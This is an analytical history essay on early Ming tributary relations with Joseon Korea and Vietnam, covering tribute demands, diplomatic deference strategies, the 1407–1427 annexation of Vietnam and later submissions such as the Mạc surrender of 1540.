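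*Perpetual Happiness* describes all this as a two-way exchange, in which the more horses, girls and young eunuchs the Korean king sent, the more gold, silver, books and silk he received. The horses can reasonably be called trade, but the girls and eunuchs can't, because they suffered for an exchange that rewarded the king.

The Ming envoys who brought these demands were themselves a burden. Many were eunuchs, and Cha describes some publicly demanding bribes. *Envoy Exchanges between Joseon Korea and Ming China* (Nguyễn 2026) lists the requests that Ming missions carried, including cooks, virgins, falcons and horses, and counts the missions by reign. The Ming sent 86 missions to Korea between 1400 and 1450, or 1.7 a year. Between 1450 and 1567 they sent only 38, about one every three years. Missions also came to proclaim edicts and deliver gifts, so the count is a crude measure of pressure,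 but such a large fall suggests the Ming court was leaving Korea alone much more than before.

### Hongwu's quarrels over letters

Relations were not yet calm in the 1390s. Hongwu had refused to recognise King U for ten years. When Taejo asked for recognition, the emperor gave him a lesser title than king, which Nguyễn translates as "National tribune". The Ming did not invest a Joseon king until 1401, after Hongwu's death.

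In 1393 the Ming closed the border to Korean envoys. Early the next year the Ming claimed to have captured a Korean raider who had attacked the Liaodong coast with seventeen ships, and staged armed demonstrations across the Yalu. Taejo wrote back that he was "ashamed to the point of sweating" but denied all the charges. He sent his son Yi Bang-won (the future King T'aejong) to Hongwu's court, despite the risk that the Ming would detain him, as they often did Korean envoys. Hongwu received the prince three times, told him not to worry about an invasion and reopened the border. He had once proposed to admit one Korean mission every three years, but now he let Joseon send three or four a year.

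The peace lasted about a year. In the autumn of 1395 Taejo sent a New Year's greeting, and Hongwu decided that it contained hidden insults. Such letters had to follow strict rules on paper, calligraphy and wording, and Hongwu's officials complained of "suspicious homophones". The letter is lost, but it may have reminded Hongwu of his peasant origins, which he had forbidden anyone to mention.

Hongwu demanded that Taejo hand over Jeong Do-jeon, his closest adviser, as the probable author of the letter. Taejo instead sent an elderly man who could hardly walk and named him as the author. The Ming detained him and other envoys, and told Taejo to send their wives and servants too because they would be staying a long time. In June 1396 a Ming envoy arrived with soldiers to escort Jeong to China. Taejo entertained the party with feasts and falcon hunts for three weeks, then refused. He said that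 Jeong had not written the letter, was 55, was needed at the finance commission and suffered from abdominal bloating. The poet Gwon Geun volunteered to go in Jeong's place.

*Comforting fictions* reports that some of the letter-writers the Ming punished in these years died in Chinese prisons and that others came home with criminals' tattoos on their faces. This quarrel ended in 1398, when Hongwu died and Yi Bang-won killed Jeong in a succession struggle.

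Cha thinks the Ming picked these fights to keep Joseon from trying to conquer Liaodong. There is good reason to agree, since Jeong also commanded the army and was training it, including on the northern border. *Comforting fictions* cites a Joseon plan to attack the Ming and take Liaodong as late as 1405, under T'aejong, who had charmed Hongwu in person eleven years earlier. If Cha is right, better manners could not have solved the problem, because the Ming's complaints about manners were a pretext and their actual worry was the army.

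### Praise as a way of setting terms

The title of Wang's *Boundless Winds of Empire* (2023) comes from a poem by Gwon Geun. On the surface, the poem celebrates the empire's limitless influence, but Wang reads it as an appeal to the Ming not to treat a civilised country like Korea as they treated other barbarians. He argues that Joseon's diplomats made this kind of appeal, in different forms, for two hundred years, praising the emperor as a moral ruler to oblige him to behave like one.

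Wang thinks that the Koreans largely created the rules of their tributary relationship with China. Early Joseon officials studied how Goryeo had dealt with the Mongols and learned to tell an emperor which imperial traditions he ought to continue. Over time the Ming came to accept the Korean version of how an emperor should treat Korea. The usual view is instead that China was a restrained and generous overlord because the tribute system required it, and that Korea was a good tributary because it followed the rules.

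*Boundless Winds of Empire* (Kuhn 2023), a review of Wang's book of the same title, explains the two techniques that Wang identifies. In the first, autoethnography, Koreans presented their country in terms that the Ming valued, as a "country of propriety and righteousness". In the second, the "imperializing mode", they urged Ming officials to live up to their own professed values.

Taejo's reply to the accusations of 1394 illustrates the second technique. Hongwu had threatened war, but Taejo thanked him for the severe reprimand, which he took as an attempt to make him a better person, and compared it to the words of a parent raising a child. If Hongwu accepted the thanks, he also accepted the role of a parent, which was inconsistent with invading Korea.

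Huh (2024), in *Joseon*, a more critical review of the book, lists the disputes in which Wang thinks Korea used this strategy. In one, over the gold and silver tribute, Korea asked a ruler who claimed to care for distant peoples to stop taking metals that Korea could barely supply. The Ming gained very little from the payments, so the emperor could look generous at almost no cost.

A second case involved water-buffalo horn, which Korean bowmakers needed and had to import. The Ming restricted the trade because horn was a military material, then later allowed it again. This reversal is better evidence for Wang, since the Ming had an obvious reason not to arm a neighbour that had once planned to seize Liaodong. But the Ming also repeatedly asked Korea for soldiers to use against their own enemies, so they may have allowed the trade because they wanted an ally with good bows.

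The third case concerns the rules that confined Korean envoys in Beijing. According to Cha, the envoys could stay for only forty days, had to keep to fixed routes and lodgings, and could not freely buy books or talk to ordinary people. Exporting history books was illegal. As a country of propriety and righteousness, Korea could fairly ask why the emperor confined its envoys, and the Ming eventually lifted the gate restriction for Koreans, but in practice the surveillance continued. In 1574 Heo Bong, a member of a Korean mission, arranged to meet a Chinese acquaintance, and a low-level official from the hostel followed him to find out whom he was seeing. When Heo and his acquaintance finally met, they had time only to agree on another meeting in the suburbs.

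To win any of these concessions, Korean envoys needed a good argument and had to know where to take it, because several Ming agencies handled foreign missions and fought one another over them. The envoys used family connections at court, some of which presumably came from the women and eunuchs Korea had sent, and they collected information constantly. Kuhn notes that Joseon ended up knowing far more about the Ming than the Ming knew about Joseon.

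The Koreans also tried to influence Ming envoys who visited Korea. After 1450 the Ming increasingly sent scholars instead of eunuchs. Joseon matched them with its best writers, and the court published the poems the two sides exchanged, along with flattering accounts of the visitors' virtue. In Wang's view this created expectations that restrained later envoys. The court also searched for traces of Gija, a Chinese nobleman who had supposedly brought civilisation to Korea in 1122 BCE. It found nothing, so it produced relics and remains at Pyongyang and showed them to Ming envoys. The story was meant to show that Korea's civilisation was as old as China's own golden age, or slightly older.

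Korea could plausibly have influenced the emperor through deference. If he valued tribute because it strengthened him in the eyes of his own subjects, as Park suggests, then a loyal vassal's complaint could embarrass him. But the clearest successes came where the Ming had little to lose, and even those requests could take a very long time. Korean envoys spent most of two centuries persuading the Ming to correct an official record that gave Taejo the wrong father. In the 1390s, when the emperor thought Korea might be a military threat, Taejo's most humble letters delayed trouble by months at best.

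The timing does not settle the matter either. Yongle died in 1424, and an emperor who fought fewer wars and wanted fewer Korean women might have asked for less without any encouragement. But the demands continued in some form for another 55 years, so his death cannot be the whole explanation. Evidence on whether other tributaries tried the same approach, and with what results, would help, but Huh complains that Wang barely compares Korea with Vietnam or Ryukyu.

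### Rites that no Chinese envoy saw

Huh mainly objects that Wang makes the Koreans too calculating. He relies on the work of the historian Choe Jongseok, who studied what early Joseon officials did when the Ming weren't watching. They seem to have been strict about deference even at home, where one would expect them to relax if it were a performance for the emperor.

Choe Jongseok's examples come from court ritual and official history. On set days the Korean king and his officials bowed towards the distant Chinese palace, and early Joseon added a ceremony congratulating the Ming emperor from afar. The court abolished the sacrifice to heaven at the round altar, which kings of Goryeo had performed although the rite was reserved for the emperor. Its historians also placed the kings of Goryeo under "hereditary houses", the heading Chinese histories used for lords, rather than under the heading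 for emperors. Choe Jongseok finds that the founders of Joseon made these reforms out of conviction, not because of Ming pressure or worry about Ming opinion. They believed in a universal civilisation that happened to have its centre in China, and they thought that a properly civilised country should keep to its rank. In the same period, the Vietnamese court presented its ruler to the Ming as a king but treated him as an emperor at home.

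This is probably the best evidence for Kang's claim that the lower-ranked states really accepted the hierarchy, and much stronger than a count of embassies. But Wang could reply in two ways. The Ming had punished Joseon severely over the wording of a greeting, so a sensible court would drill its officials in correct form all year round, not only when visitors came. The Koreans also couldn't be sure that anything would stay secret, because Ming missions arrived almost twice a year before 1450 and Korean-born eunuchs served in the Chinese palace.

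The heaven rite fits neither account perfectly. King Sejo revived it in the 1450s, and it lapsed again in the 1460s. He would hardly have revived it if everyone at court had believed that only an emperor could sacrifice to heaven, or if the rite had been too dangerous.

The Korean alphabet raised a similar problem. King Sejong had it ready by 1443. The next year a group of his scholars protested that only barbarians had their own scripts, and that Korea would be ashamed if China heard about it. Their petition shows that they cared both about being civilised and about what the Chinese would think. Sejong went ahead, and Korea kept writing to the Ming in Chinese. Wang thinks the court handled the alphabet and the heaven rite carefully to avoid a dispute with the Ming over legitimacy, and that nationalism had little to do with either.

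Belief explains why officials took trouble over a history book they were writing about their own past kings. It doesn't explain well why the court invented archaeological evidence for Gija, or why Taejo named a feeble old man as the author of a letter. Strategy explains the petitions and the entertainment, but it explains the domestic reforms less easily. The two readings are also compatible. A diplomat who sincerely believes that emperors should be kind may well be better at shaming one. Choe Jongseok allows that Koreans could believe in their rank and still bargain hard for their interests, and Wang accepts that Confucian ideals mattered to the people he studies.

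The difference matters for judging how far the Korean case applies elsewhere. If Wang is right, a weaker party could learn the technique and use it on a stronger one without believing any of it. On Choe Jongseok's account, much of the deference came from a conviction Koreans already held, and a weaker party can't adopt a conviction just because it would be useful.

### What Korea decided for itself

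Korea had almost complete control over its own succession. In 1408 Yongle received T'aejong's eldest son three times in Nanjing, gave him many presents and promised to protect the dynasty. Ten years later T'aejong disinherited the young man for violence and lechery and abdicated in favour of his third son, Sejong. Yongle could have objected, since he had met and favoured the original heir, but he sent a eunuch to invest Sejong.

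Koreans also used Ming recognition against one another. When Yi Bang-won visited Hongwu in 1394, the emperor called him "Crown Prince". Taejo had chosen a younger half-brother as heir, but Yi Bang-won did not correct the emperor, and four years later he overturned the succession by force. Prince Suyang, later King Sejo, went further, using diplomacy with the Ming to help him take the throne from his nephew in 1455. As king, Huh writes, he used Ming envoys and Ming language for goals of his own that conflicted with Ming authority. The emperor's approval was valuable in Seoul because it came from outside Korean politics, though the Ming, like the Qing with Gia Long, tended to recognise whoever was in control.

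The kings made laws, appointed officials and trained armies, and Sejong gave the country a script. They also received tribute from some of the Jurchens, the peoples to the north who would later call themselves Manchus. But they competed with the Ming for Jurchen allegiance and usually lost, and far more Jurchen groups swore loyalty to the emperor.

The Ming decided other matters. Hongwu chose the country's name, though from two that Taejo had sent him. Ming officials decided how long Korean envoys could stay in Beijing and whether bowmakers could buy horn. Joseon could refuse to surrender a minister if it was willing to risk war, but it did not refuse to send girls in the early fifteenth century. Their families' rank did not protect the women sent to Yongle in 1408, who came from the gentry, the class that staffed the Korean government.

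## The Ming annexation of Vietnam and the return to tribute, 1406–1431

Hongwu's list of fifteen countries that his descendants were not to invade did not protect Vietnam for long. The list was part of a set of injunctions that he revised until 1395. These also told his descendants to guard against the Mongols, whom he considered the greatest danger to the dynasty. Kang and colleagues note that the list included Japan as well as Vietnam and Korea. According to Hui, Hongwu also promised the Vietnamese that the Ming would stay out of their internal affairs if they accepted tributary status. But only the reigning emperor could enforce the list or the promise. Hongwu died in 1398. His son Yongle sent an army into Vietnam in 1406 and made the country a Chinese province the next year.

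### The king and the claimant

Vietnam was already weak before the Ming invaded in 1406. Champa, its southern neighbour, had invaded four times between 1371 and 1383 and devastated the capital, Thăng Long (now Hanoi). The Trần dynasty, which the Ming had recognised, gradually lost control to a minister, Hồ Quý Ly. In 1400 he deposed the king and founded his own dynasty.

Trần refugees repeatedly asked Yongle to restore the old royal house. He instead began by investing Hồ Quý Ly's son as king in the winter of 1403, according to *The Price of Glory*, the chapter on Vietnam in the Yongle biography *Perpetual Happiness*.

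But the Hồ also had quarrels with the Ming. The Ming court annals, which Geoff Wade translated in *Southeast Asia in the Ming Shi-lu*, record them in detail. In August 1403 envoys from Champa complained of frequent Vietnamese attacks, and Yongle agreed to send Vietnam a warning. The next year the prefect of Siming, on the Chinese side of the border, reported that Vietnamese troops had occupied land his family had held for generations. *The Great Ming Code and the Human Realm* recounts that Hongwu had already sent two officials to settle this dispute in 1396, after the same prefect complained.

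Then a man named Trần Thiêm Bình appeared at the Ming court and said he was a grandson of a Trần king. According to Yongle, the Hồ court admitted its guilt and asked for Thiêm Bình's return so that it could serve him as its lord. Yongle sent him back with an escort of 5,000 soldiers.

The entry for 4 April 1406 in *Southeast Asia in the Ming Shi-lu* records that Vietnamese officials met the party with grain, cattle and wine, and bowed and danced when they saw Thiêm Bình. When the Chinese commander, Huang Zhong, asked why the king had not come, they said he was slightly ill. Huang's scouts found only welcoming crowds with pots of broth, so he went on into the mountains. The Vietnamese attacked there in heavy rain, on a narrow forest road. They killed Thiêm Bình and destroyed the bridge ahead of the escort.

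The Vietnamese commander then bowed from a distance. He said that his people would never dare oppose the great nation, but that Thiêm Bình was a commoner who had deceived the emperor. He added that his king would send a letter of apology. Huang could not advance and took his troops back to China.

The Hồ court's conduct was an unusually clear case of formal deference without obedience. The court wanted to kill the emperor's candidate for the throne and remain a tributary in good standing, and it seems to have thought an apology might be enough.

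### Was China invited?

Kang and colleagues call the occupation an anomaly. They write that the Ming intervened at the request of "the properly invested Vietnamese leader who was facing an internal rebellion", but a few lines later they say the appeal came from a member of the deposed Trần family. The properly invested leader in 1406 was Hồ Quý Ly's son, whom the Ming attacked. Kang and colleagues also claim that the Vietnamese "wiped out" the escort. This doesn't fit the Ming annals, although Yongle did complain that some of his soldiers had been killed or injured.

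A more careful version of their argument has some merit. The Hồ court did ask for Thiêm Bình's return, however dishonestly, and plenty of Vietnamese disliked the new dynasty. *Sustainable International Leadership* (Womack 2010) cites the Vietnamese historian Lê Thành Khôi, who admits that Hồ Quý Ly's radical reforms were so unpopular that the Ming promise to restore the Trần did much to quiet opposition to the invasion. But the exiles had asked for a Trần king rather than a Chinese governor.

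The tributary relationship also gave Yongle a reason to intervene. An emperor who recognises one family as the lawful rulers of a country can claim a duty to act when somebody overthrows them, but he does not have to act on it. After an earlier usurpation in Vietnam, Yongle's father, Hongwu, had only refused tribute, and he didn't invade Korea when Joseon's founder overthrew Goryeo. The rules of tribute were much the same in all three cases, but Yongle was more aggressive than his father, and the Hồ had killed a man under his protection.

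Investiture alone gave the Hồ very little protection. The Ming had recognized Hồ Quý Ly's son as king less than three years before Yongle ordered the invasion. But the Hồ were not careful in their deference, so the case doesn't show that careful deference failed.

### From restoration to annexation

Yongle ordered the invasion on 18 July 1406. He accused the Hồ of killing three kings and most of the Trần family, attacking Champa, encroaching on the Chinese border and taxing their people cruelly. He told his generals not to loot, damage graves, carry off women or kill anyone who surrendered. Once they had captured the Hồ, they were to put "a worthy male descendant" of the Trần on the throne, make sure the country was at peace, and leave. The entry for that day in *Southeast Asia in the Ming Shi-lu* records both the accusations and the instructions.

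The Ming announced an army of 800,000, probably to frighten the Vietnamese. Kang and colleagues put it at 215,000, and Womack notes that this was as large as the forces Yongle sent against the Mongols. One column entered from Guangxi and another from Yunnan. The senior general died on the way, and command passed to Zhang Fu, who was thirty. He had wooden tablets carved with a list of Hồ Quý Ly's crimes and floated down the Red River. By late January 1407 the Ming had the upper hand across the delta, and in June they caught Hồ Quý Ly and his sons, who had fled south by sea.

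The Ming did not enthrone a Trần. Their official explanation was that the Hồ had left no Trần heir alive. Zhang Fu gathered what remained of the old Trần court and received a petition asking for Vietnam to become a Chinese province again, as it had been under the Han and Tang. Yongle accepted the petition within weeks of Hồ Quý Ly's capture and renamed the country Jiaozhi, its old Han name.

The petitioners were in no position to refuse the general who had assembled them. The claim that no Trần heir existed is also doubtful. The Vietnamese annals describe Trần Ngỗi, who soon led a revolt, as a son of a former Trần king. After his capture, a nephew took over. Ming sources call Trần Ngỗi a minor official from a hill people. That may be true, but twenty years later, when the Ming needed a Trần king in order to withdraw, they accepted one without much trouble.

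Wade (2004), in *Ming China and Southeast Asia in the 15th Century*, treats the invasion as one of three forms of Ming colonialism, alongside the gradual absorption of the Tai states in the uplands of Southeast Asia and the armed voyages to Southeast Asia and the Indian Ocean. On this view, the annexation was part of a Ming expansion in several directions at once.

The court annals can't settle whether Yongle meant to annex Vietnam from the start. Court historians compiled each emperor's annals after his death, so they wrote Yongle's after 1424, when his successors were struggling to hold Vietnam or looking for a way out. A court that wanted to withdraw and leave a Trần king on the throne had a motive for preserving an order that made this the original aim. The order may well still be genuine. On 30 November 1407, with the new province already in place, Yongle told Zhang Fu to bring the army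 home once everything was secure, which suggests that he didn't expect a long war. The instruction doesn't show whether he had ever intended to let the Vietnamese govern themselves.

### What direct rule changed

The Vietnamese now lost all self-rule, at least on paper. The Ming set up the three offices of an ordinary Chinese province, for administration, judicial inspection and the army, and divided the country into 15 prefectures, 41 subprefectures and 210 counties. They counted more than three million "pacified" people and over two and a half million "indigenous" ones. Chinese officials held the top posts, but the Ming appointed Vietnamese to minor ones and brought Vietnamese students to the national university.

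Under the new rules, the Vietnamese had to wear Chinese dress and hairstyles, and men could not cut their hair short. In August 1407 the new administration reported that the Vietnamese venerated the Buddha but did not know how to sacrifice properly to the spirits. The court approved its proposal to set up altars to the wind, clouds, thunder and rain, among others. *Fourth Chinese domination of Vietnam*, an encyclopedia article, quotes a harsher order for the invading army to burn all books except Buddhist and Taoist texts and destroy every inscribed stone that the Vietnamese had put up. If the quotation is accurate, the Ming were trying to erase Vietnam's record of itself as a separate country well before they formally annexed it.

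Yongle also took goods. *The Price of Glory* lists what the province sent him each year. In 1423 the goods included 1,747 bolts of silk, 10,000 fans and 5,000 catties (about three tonnes) of a wood used for palace doors and red dye. A eunuch named Ma Ji searched the country for gold, gems and pearls.

The Ming state, though, probably lost more than it gained by ruling Vietnam. Womack reports that the local economy could not support the garrison, so the Ming had to ship in rice from China. Good officials avoided the province because it was dangerous and full of disease. In 1420 an inspector found that most of the Chinese officials there were untrained southerners who had failed the higher examinations. The Ming did gain some 9,000 skilled Vietnamese who moved to China, including makers of better firearms and the architect Nguyễn An, who helped design the new capital at Beijing. But the Ming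 had recruited most of them early on, and had to keep paying for the garrison every year.

### Two rebels who offered tribute

Trần Ngỗi's rebels badly defeated the general Mu Sheng and killed Yongle's minister of war before Zhang Fu returned and captured their leader in 1409. Trần Ngỗi's nephew, Trần Quý Khoáng, took over. He sent Yongle repeated tribute and asked to be recognized as king. Vietnam had lived under this arrangement before 1407, and Yongle had promised it in his own war order. But Yongle would only make him a provincial commissioner, a Chinese official in charge of civil affairs. The fighting resumed, and the Ming captured Trần Quý Khoáng in 1414.

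In 1418 Lê Lợi began the revolt that succeeded. He came from the village of Lam Sơn, near Thanh Hóa, and had served the Ming as a local chief. Many people reportedly believed that Ma Ji had taken Lê Lợi's nine-year-old daughter for Yongle's harem. Lê Lợi was one of about thirty resistance leaders who appeared between 1415 and 1424, and he fought mostly by ambush with small, mobile bands.

For years Lê Lợi did badly. The Ming beat him so thoroughly in 1422 that he asked for peace, and in 1423 hunger forced him to disband his followers. Yongle's death in the summer of 1424 gave the rebels new hope, and they gathered again. The Ming offered Lê Lợi the post of prefect of Thanh Hóa, but he took the offer as a sign of weakness and refused.

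By then the Ming were also short of men. In June 1426 the commander Chen Zhi told the court that the garrisons were too small, and proposed moving 2,600 soldiers from the military farms to combat. This might have helped for a season, but taking men off the farms would not have improved the food supply. In November, when a column under Yuan Liang reached a river, a local officer on the Ming side warned of an ambush. Yuan crossed anyway and lost the battle.

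Lê Lợi then besieged the provincial capital. In March 1427 its commander, Wang Tong, reported winning a great victory there and killing tens of thousands of rebels. Ming generals' body counts are generally unreliable, and this one is more doubtful than most because within weeks the court was raising more troops to relieve the province. The order of 29 March called up 45,200 men from much of China. They included 10,000 picked soldiers from Nanjing who, in Wade's translation, had earlier gone to "the Western Ocean", presumably on the great naval voyages.

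The relief force had about 100,000 men in two columns. Lê Lợi destroyed the larger at the Chi Lăng pass, on the road from Guangxi, and its commander, Liu Sheng, died in the fighting. Mu Sheng, leading the other column from Yunnan, retreated when he heard the news, but the Vietnamese pursued and defeated his column too.

### Leaving

Ming officials had long disagreed about whether Vietnam belonged in the empire. According to the historian who blogs as Le Minh Khai, some thought the Vietnamese were barbarians, best left outside the empire in a kingdom of their own. Others argued that Vietnam was rightly a province because the Han and Tang had ruled it. Lê Lợi's adviser Nguyễn Trãi encouraged the first view, writing to a Ming officer that the emperors of antiquity had governed only nine regions and that Vietnam lay outside all of them. In a proclamation for Vietnamese readers, he argued instead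 that their country was as civilised as China.

The cost of the war strengthened the first view. Womack writes that it created a peace faction in Beijing, which included the Xuande emperor, who came to the throne in 1425. If so, Xuande was slow to act on his doubts. Around the end of 1425 his court was still complaining that the war had gone on for eight years and threatening to blame its commanders if they had not won by spring. More than a year later, it sent the relief armies. Probably Xuande wanted to be rid of the province but wouldn't give it up while his generals might still win. In 1427 he concluded that the Vietnamese were ungovernable and the province was not worth its cost.

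Wang Tong made a pact with Lê Lợi and let him write to the emperor, together with a letter from Trần Cảo, the Trần claimant whom Lê Lợi was putting forward as king. According to the entry for 3 January 1428 in *Southeast Asia in the Ming Shi-lu*, Wang then marched his army out "without awaiting the Court's orders". The annals count 86,640 people who returned to China. Hui and Womack both treat this number as soldiers, but it also includes officials, clerks and their families. Lê Lợi kept some others behind.

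The settlement let the Ming claim that they had achieved their original aim. They recognised Trần Cảo, so a Trần was king again, and Vietnam went back to sending tribute. Lê Lợi let the defeated soldiers go home with several thousand horses instead of massacring them, and he did not ask the emperor to treat him as an equal.

Lê Lợi soon removed Trần Cảo and took the throne himself, as Hồ Quý Ly had done in 1400, but he made much more effort to apologize. He sent Beijing a golden statue of himself to receive the punishment he deserved, and wrote that he would be "content with my rank of vassal" and pay the customary tribute. Nguyễn Trãi drafted letters admitting guilt, giving thanks and congratulating members of the imperial family.

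The Ming recognised Lê Lợi in stages. According to a history that Kang and colleagues quote, the Ming recognised him as king in 1431. But in the edict they also quote, the Xuande emperor sends him a seal and orders him to take charge of the country's affairs only "temporarily". The difference was small in practice, because the Ming had no army left in Vietnam and did not try again to annex it.

Le Minh Khai objects to calling any of this independence, because Vietnam went from tributary kingdom to province and back, and Lê Lợi never claimed a place outside the emperor's order. That is right about Vietnam's formal rank, but it matters less for self-rule, since after 1427 the Vietnamese again chose their own kings and officials and collected their own taxes.

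### What made the Ming accept tribute again

Hui and Womack argue that the Ming learned from defeat to leave Vietnam alone, and the Ming's treatment of two rebels, Trần Quý Khoáng and Lê Lợi, is strong evidence for this. Both men offered tribute in return for recognition as king. Quý Khoáng had a claim to royal blood, which Lê Lợi lacked. Yet the Ming refused Quý Khoáng when they expected to beat him and accepted Lê Lợi after he had beaten them. Deference alone can't explain the difference, because both men offered it.

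China also had a new emperor, Xuande, who was less committed to Vietnam than his grandfather had been. But he was still sending large armies there in 1427, so his weaker commitment does not explain the timing.

Womack thinks this defeat changed Chinese policy for good because it came at the height of Ming power. Earlier dynasties could believe that Vietnam had broken away while China was weak and would return when China was strong. After 1427 that was no longer believable. The Mongol defeat in the 1280s is a problem for this argument. The Mongols ruled China and were the strongest military power in the world when the Vietnamese drove them out, yet the Ming tried again 120 years later. Womack might answer that the Ming did not regard a Mongol failure as a Chinese one. Hui's explanation fits the Mongol case better. She argues that each dynasty had to learn for itself how much it would lose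 in a war in Vietnam, which would also help explain why the Qing sent an army in 1788.

Neither of them thinks victory was enough. In Womack's view, if Lê Lợi had humiliated the Ming, they would have come back for revenge whatever the losses, and Vietnam would have suffered more than China from another war. That is plausible but hard to test, because Vietnamese rulers who defeated armies from China usually submitted soon afterwards. Lê Hoàn sent tribute to the Song in 983, two years after repelling their invasion. The Trần sent it to the Mongols after the third invasion, and the Tây Sơn sent apologies and tribute to the Qing after driving them out in 1789.

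## Vietnam after 1431: emperor at home, king to China

For four and a half centuries after Lê Lợi's settlement with the Ming, the ruler of Vietnam usually had two titles. His subjects called him emperor and counted the years by his reign title, but in letters to Beijing he was a king and a vassal. *Tongking Gulf under Reconquest* (Yamazaki, 2013) describes the Lê rulers sending tribute as kings of An Nam while governing at home as the "Southern Emperor".

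The practice predated the Lê. Yu (2009), in *Vietnam-China Relations in the 19th Century*, traces it to Đinh Bộ Lĩnh in the tenth century and finds that the title of emperor mattered a good deal at home. Lê Văn Hưu, a thirteenth-century historian, dated Vietnam's full independence from 966, when Đinh Bộ Lĩnh took the throne as emperor. He rejected 939 because the ruler at that time had called himself only a king, even though he had beaten a Chinese army. In 973, Đinh Bộ Lĩnh was sending envoys to the Song.

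### Two vocabularies

Vietnamese officials kept the two titles apart by using different words for different readers.

| | In Vietnam | In letters to China |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler | Emperor, with his own reign title | King and vassal |
| The country | Đại Việt, and from 1839 Đại Nam ("Great South") | An Nam, and from 1803 Việt Nam |
| China | The Northern Country | The Heavenly Court |
| A mission to China | "Going to" the Ming or the Qing | Bringing tribute |
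| The relationship | *Bang giao*, "relations between states" (from the late eighteenth century) | Lord and vassal |

Yu finds that the main Vietnamese court history uses the word "tribute" only for missions that neighbours such as Champa and Cambodia sent to Vietnam, never for Vietnam's own missions to China.

Chinese and Vietnamese scholars understood each other well because they read the same classics and wrote to each other in the same literary language. In *Ming China and Vietnam*, Baldanza (2016) thinks this was part of the problem. Educated Vietnamese saw north and south as two realms with an equal claim to classical civilisation, each under its own emperor. The Chinese court held that there could be only one emperor, who ruled everything under heaven. Koreans gave the answer the Ming wanted to hear. When a Chinese official asked Ch'oe Pu, a Korean visitor in the 1480s, whether his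 king was called emperor, Ch'oe replied that there are not two suns in heaven.

Baldanza thinks the Ming court probably knew that its tributaries used grander language at home, and that it normally ignored this. Chinese officials had good reasons not to raise the subject. Enforcing the rule that there was only one emperor would have meant fighting in a country where the Ming had already lost a large army. Border officials would have had to do much of the work, and they controlled most of the information that reached Beijing. Yamazaki suspects that they hid a Vietnamese usurpation from the emperor for several years because they feared he would start a war over it.

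### The Mạc submission of 1540

The usurper was Mạc Đăng Dung, a general who took the throne from the Lê in 1527. Two years later he abdicated in favour of his son but kept running the government. From 1528 he tried to send embassies to the Ming, but Chinese border guards turned them back. In 1536 the Jiajing emperor (r. 1521–1567) had an heir, expected congratulations from his tributaries, and noticed that Vietnam had sent no tribute for more than twenty years. His ministries of War and Rites proposed an invasion.

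Both sides of the debate in Beijing cited Hongwu's order to his descendants not to invade Vietnam. Xia Yan, a senior minister who wanted war, argued that the order had protected only the Trần dynasty, which no longer existed. Tang Zhou, a vice-minister of revenue, thought it still applied. He added that a war would be ruinously expensive, that the northern border was more dangerous, and that China was better off when the Vietnamese fought each other. The order gave opponents of the war a respectable argument, but it did not stop the emperor from preparing to invade.

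In 1537 Trịnh Duy Liêu, an envoy from the exiled Lê court, reached Beijing to ask for help. He had waited two years in Champa and then travelled secretly on a merchant ship. The Ming investigated him, believed him, and charged Mạc Đăng Dung with ten crimes. Several were about violence against the Lê family, including poisoning a king. Others were about rank. He had called himself "Retired Emperor", proclaimed new reign titles and appointed officials without Ming permission. The Lê had also used reign titles and appointed their own officials for over a century without being punished.

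That autumn the Ming caught Vietnamese spies carrying a copy of Mạc Đăng Dung's *Great Pronouncements*, 59 articles he had written for officials to read aloud to the people. He had taken the title from a work by Hongwu, and he used the emperor's special word for "I" and claimed to rule by the mandate of Heaven. Jiajing was furious. Baldanza argues that Mạc Đăng Dung meant the text for the Vietnamese, to convince them that he was the proper heir to the Lê. Lê Lợi had issued a text with a similar title in 1427, apparently without the Ming finding out.

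The Mạc and the Ming border officials spent the next three years looking for a way to avoid war. Cai Jing, the governor-general of Guangdong and Guangxi, had advised against invading. In 1538 Mạc Đăng Dung's son wrote a curt letter offering to surrender. He said that his father had taken power because the people insisted, and that the Ming did not need maps of Vietnam because their own gazetteer already had some. Cai Jing rejected the letter as improper in style. The son's humbler second letter reached the border in March 1539. He enclosed maps and census figures, declared that his land and people belonged to the Heavenly Court, and blamed his family's failure to report the change of ruler on hasty "barbarian customs". Baldanza concludes that Ming officials probably coached him.

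Mạc Đăng Dung took over the correspondence when his son died in 1540, and he still refused to admit four of the ten charges. Baldanza thinks these were that he had driven out the king, forced the king's mother to marry him, poisoned the next king and chased away the heir. He was willing to apologise for paperwork and missing tribute, although he had been trying to send tribute all along.

Weng Wanda, another border official, advised the Ming commander that the best policy was to leave Vietnam to the Mạc and "announce success". The second best was to frighten them into obedience, and the worst was to fight. The Ming combined the first two. They massed troops on the border, and one of Weng's colleagues told Mạc Đăng Dung that he was preparing 14,000 copies of a letter offering rewards to anyone who killed Mạc.

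The surrender took place on 30 November 1540 at the border gate in Guangxi. The Vietnamese had asked for a dress rehearsal and held it in an upstairs room of the gate. Mạc Đăng Dung then came through with his nephew and a party of officials, all barefoot and with ropes around their necks. He crawled forward, bowed five times and knocked his head on the ground three times before a set of imperial orders. He was by then a retired emperor, and had put his grandson on the throne earlier that year.

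He gave the Ming some border villages near Qinzhou, on the coast. The next year Jiajing recognised him as a military commissioner, a lower title than king that sounded like a post inside the empire. But no Chinese commissioners or tax collectors came to Vietnam, and the Mạc kept the capital until the Lê drove them out in 1592. Yu points out that the Ming and then the Qing protected the family after that, so it kept Cao Bằng, a province on the Chinese border, until 1677.

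Many later Vietnamese historians condemned the submission as a betrayal. An article summarised by Southeast Asian Archaeology (2022) argues that the humility was a formality and a ploy, and that the Mạc remained independent. This seems right about who governed, but the lost villages were more than a formality. Lutz (2022), in an encyclopedia article, writes that the Ming weakened Vietnam by recognising two rulers in a divided country.

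The ceremony worked partly because so many people on the Chinese side wanted it to. The Jiajing emperor wanted obedience, and his border officials wanted to avoid a war they would have to organise and might lose. The Mạc gave these officials something they could report as a victory. It is hard to say whether that would have been enough to prevent a war without the memory of 1427, because opponents of the war kept bringing up the rebellions and deaths during the occupation.

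### The expedition of 1788–1789

The Qing intervened in Vietnam for a similar reason, but with less caution. In 1788 the last Lê king, who had lost his capital to the Tây Sơn rebels, appealed to the Qing, his overlord. A Qing army marched in and restored him. The Tây Sơn leader Nguyễn Huệ then declared himself emperor, marched north and routed the Qing early in 1789, ending the Lê king's reign.

Nobody knows how many Qing soldiers took part. The Chinese figure is 8,000 and the Vietnamese figure is 200,000. Neither is very reliable, because victors tend to exaggerate the size of the army they beat and losers tend to understate the size of the one they lost.

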